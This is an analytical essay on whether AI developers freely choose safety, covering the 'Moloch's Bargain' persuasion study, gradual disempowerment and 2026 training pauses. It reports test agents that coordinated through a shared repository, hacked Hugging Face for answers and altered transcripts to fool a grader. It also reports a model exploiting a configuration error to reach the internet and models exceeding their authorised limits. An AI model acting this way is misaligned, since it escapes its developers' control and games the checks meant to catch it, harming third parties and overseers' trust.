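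Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a system, of which 80 are honest, 10 cheat clumsily and 10 cheat skilfully. The developer catches and discards nine of the clumsy cheats but only one of the skilful ones. Cheats fall from 20% of the versions to 11%, but nine of the ten that remain are skilful, so the remaining cheats are harder to find on average.

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, its agents began to communicate through a software repository that their closed test environments shared. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where they expected to find some of the answers, and tried to trick the automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI had lost control of the agents' actions, but it still decided which models to train and copy, so by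 Boudry and Friederich's test the agents were not feral. The attempt to trick the grader is harder to reconcile with Boudry and Friederich's optimism, because developers also use automated graders in training, where a successful trick would earn a high score and make the model more likely to repeat it.

Two months before that attack, Boudry discussed a newer paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Müller and his colleagues distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. They warn that AI systems able to evolve might be dangerous long before they match human intelligence. Boudry thinks such a future is further away than they suggest, but he takes the danger seriously. He points out that after centuries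 of effort, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

### Models trained to win customers and votes

An experiment shows what can happen when the audience doing the selecting can't check the facts. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote competing pitches. Another AI model played 20 customers with different personalities, who chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning pitches. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They did the same for campaign statements and social media posts, and tested the trained models on new examples.

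The trained models became slightly more persuasive. With the variant method, they beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

Most kinds of bad conduct also became more common, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. El and Zou used a further AI model to detect such faults, and had people check its accuracy. With the variant method, the shares of messages with each fault were:

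| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

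El and Zou's headline figures sound more dramatic than the absolute changes because they are relative. In their 14% rise in deceptive marketing, the share of Llama's pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. They pair this with a 6.3% gain in sales, which came from the simpler training method.

The results also don't show that misleading claims helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, and Llama's posts won more readers while containing less disinformation. Training on an audience's favourites may simply have made the models less accurate. El and Zou could test this by training a model on randomly chosen messages and checking whether its errors increase as much.

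As Hendrycks would have predicted, deception increased in most cases even though nobody in the experiment asked for it. But a developer could discard every false pitch before training. The experiment doesn't measure how many sales that developer would lose, so we don't know how much competitive pressure an honest developer would face.

### When institutions no longer need people

Even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, people might lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People can also steer institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

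In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A coffee shop serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, the workers lose that income, and businesses have less reason to care what they want. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but it has much less reason to do so if its revenue comes mainly from taxes on AI companies' profits.

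No one has to want this outcome. A firm where people check every decision will lose customers to a firm that lets AI systems decide faster. Managers who expect to automate a job in five years stop training people for it now, and young people stop learning it, which gives the firm even more reason to automate. People might ask the state to protect their incomes, but by then the companies that gained from automation can spend more on influencing the state. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process.

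At first, people may get richer while their share of spending shrinks. Suppose people direct 90 of every 100 dollars spent in an economy and AI-run businesses direct the other 10. People's spending grows by 2% a year and the businesses' spending by 10%. After fifty years, people spend about 2.7 times as much as before but direct only 17% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In their more extreme case, AI systems also outbid people for land and energy, and people in a rich economy struggle to afford necessities.

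Earlier machines also replaced workers, who then found other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because those machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do, and AI systems may take over that judgement as well.

People could also live on dividends instead of wages while AI systems compete on their behalf, as in the strategy-stealing argument. This would help only people who own assets or whose government shares the profits with them. Owners would also have to keep control of businesses that may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to check. Their property rights would depend on a state that may also no longer need them.

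Some institutions might keep serving people out of habit or principle. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, but it is only a partial test of this because it was a democracy before it found the oil and still relies on its citizens' work and taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Progress could be interrupted if, for example, millions of consumers lost their incomes, because AI companies might then lose the revenue that pays for new models, or voters might force a halt while governments still needed them. An interruption would give people more time, but the incentives to replace workers would probably return along with growth.

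### Promises and pauses in 2026

Developers decide which AI systems to build and copy, so it matters how freely they can decide. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its willingness to put safety ahead of speed would depend on how far ahead it was.

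The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 put developers under pressure to slow down. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety to keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, and employees of leading AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare case of the major labs agreeing on something so critical, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

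Later that month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

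Anthropic went further on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed its next model's *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

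In Boudry and Friederich's terms, the waiting period is a way for the breeder to keep control. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Amodei thinks today's AI can't build its own successor without people but may be able to in the near future. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI system that designed its successors intelligently would not be selecting blindly. But people would no longer be choosing the successors. The waiting period gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

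### Whether the pauses were costly

OpenAI's two training pauses are weak evidence of free choice. Each followed a breach that the company had to fix anyway, and the second lasted only 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so a company that cared only about lawsuits might have paused too. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more in lost sales than the pauses did, although businesses might not have wanted to buy an agent that exceeds its authority.

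Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because no incident forced it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead. However, smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted this research will make up for part of the delay. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, which is harder to reverse quickly than a schedule change.

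The delay also came while development was speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim in early November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. If that is right and the pace continues, a year with a complete six-week stop would still contain as much development as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since it had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days before the announcement.

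Investors apparently did not punish Anthropic for the delay. In a Chinese version of its article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, UA.News reports that the company's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Anthropic also joined a major share index that day and received a favourable rating from a broker, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down may even suit the developers, because each new model costs more than the last and investors want a path to profit.

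How much Anthropic stood to lose by waiting also depended on its competitors. OpenAI's pauses reduced that loss, but Google seems to have increased it by releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. That is not a strong source, but if it is right, Anthropic held back while a major competitor kept releasing models.

Politics probably reduced the disadvantage of self-restraint further. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. A company that expects strict rules next year loses less by adopting some of them now, and may gain more influence over what the rules will be.

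Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and to restrict the most capable models until their developers have adequate safeguards. He says only a law can ensure widespread compliance. The wheat farmer who wanted to raise wages would have said the same. But a developer might also ask for a law to keep out competitors, since firms can lobby for rules that cost their rivals more. The American Conservative makes this accusation, and Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that the biggest developers would write rules only they could afford to follow.

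Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where the cutoff would be. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation of regulatory capture because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Sincere and cynical developers would both ask for a law, so the request alone is little evidence of Amodei's motives.

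Developers can't easily replace the law with a private agreement. If they agreed to slow down together, a court might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Governments chose to make competition law, and it may prevent developers from agreeing to compete less.

They would also need a way to check that everyone was complying. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would raise these limits as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that developers calculate this measure differently, which makes their models hard to compare.

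An American law wouldn't bind foreign competitors. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American developer trains two frontier models a year and each waiting period delays it by one month, while Chinese developers don't wait, a six-month lead disappears in three years. As with the legislature that raised farm wages, the law would last only if other countries adopted it or the United States found a way to hold them back.

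Amodei's second essay argues that developers and governments can largely decide how dangerous AI becomes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. So far, events support the narrower claim that a rich company near the front can delay one stage of its work for some weeks. No developer has yet shown that it would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it.

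### What later conduct would show

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety work by January. If it extends the delay while Google and Chinese developers keep releasing better models, that will be much stronger evidence of choice than the first six weeks. UA.News cites an estimate that a longer delay could start to affect the company's results in the second half of 2027, so the cost would become visible. If Anthropic instead resumes as soon as a competitor pulls ahead, with the same safeguards it considered inadequate in November, competition will be the better explanation.

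The 14-day rule will be a useful test because it applies to every new frontier model. An outsider could compare how strictly Anthropic follows it when the company is ahead and when it is behind. Developers could make this easier by publishing their training schedules in advance, since nobody can measure a delay without knowing the original date. It would also help to know which projects developers cancelled for safety reasons before anyone outside had heard of them, since those cancellations could not have won praise from voters or regulators.

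Developers' support for regulation will be more informative about their motives once a bill sets a threshold. A company that backs a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors is probably not trying to shut them out. Its support would also be informative if it kept backing the rule, and followed it voluntarily, after its competitors had defeated it in Congress.

Developers may have listened to appeals for restraint partly because of their employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. A company that needs scarce researchers has to take such protests seriously. If AI systems take over most of the research, as they have taken over most of Anthropic's coding, the researchers will lose much of that influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe this process, which could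 happen inside AI companies before it happens to whole societies. One sign would be developers changing course less often in response to their employees as AI systems do more of the work.
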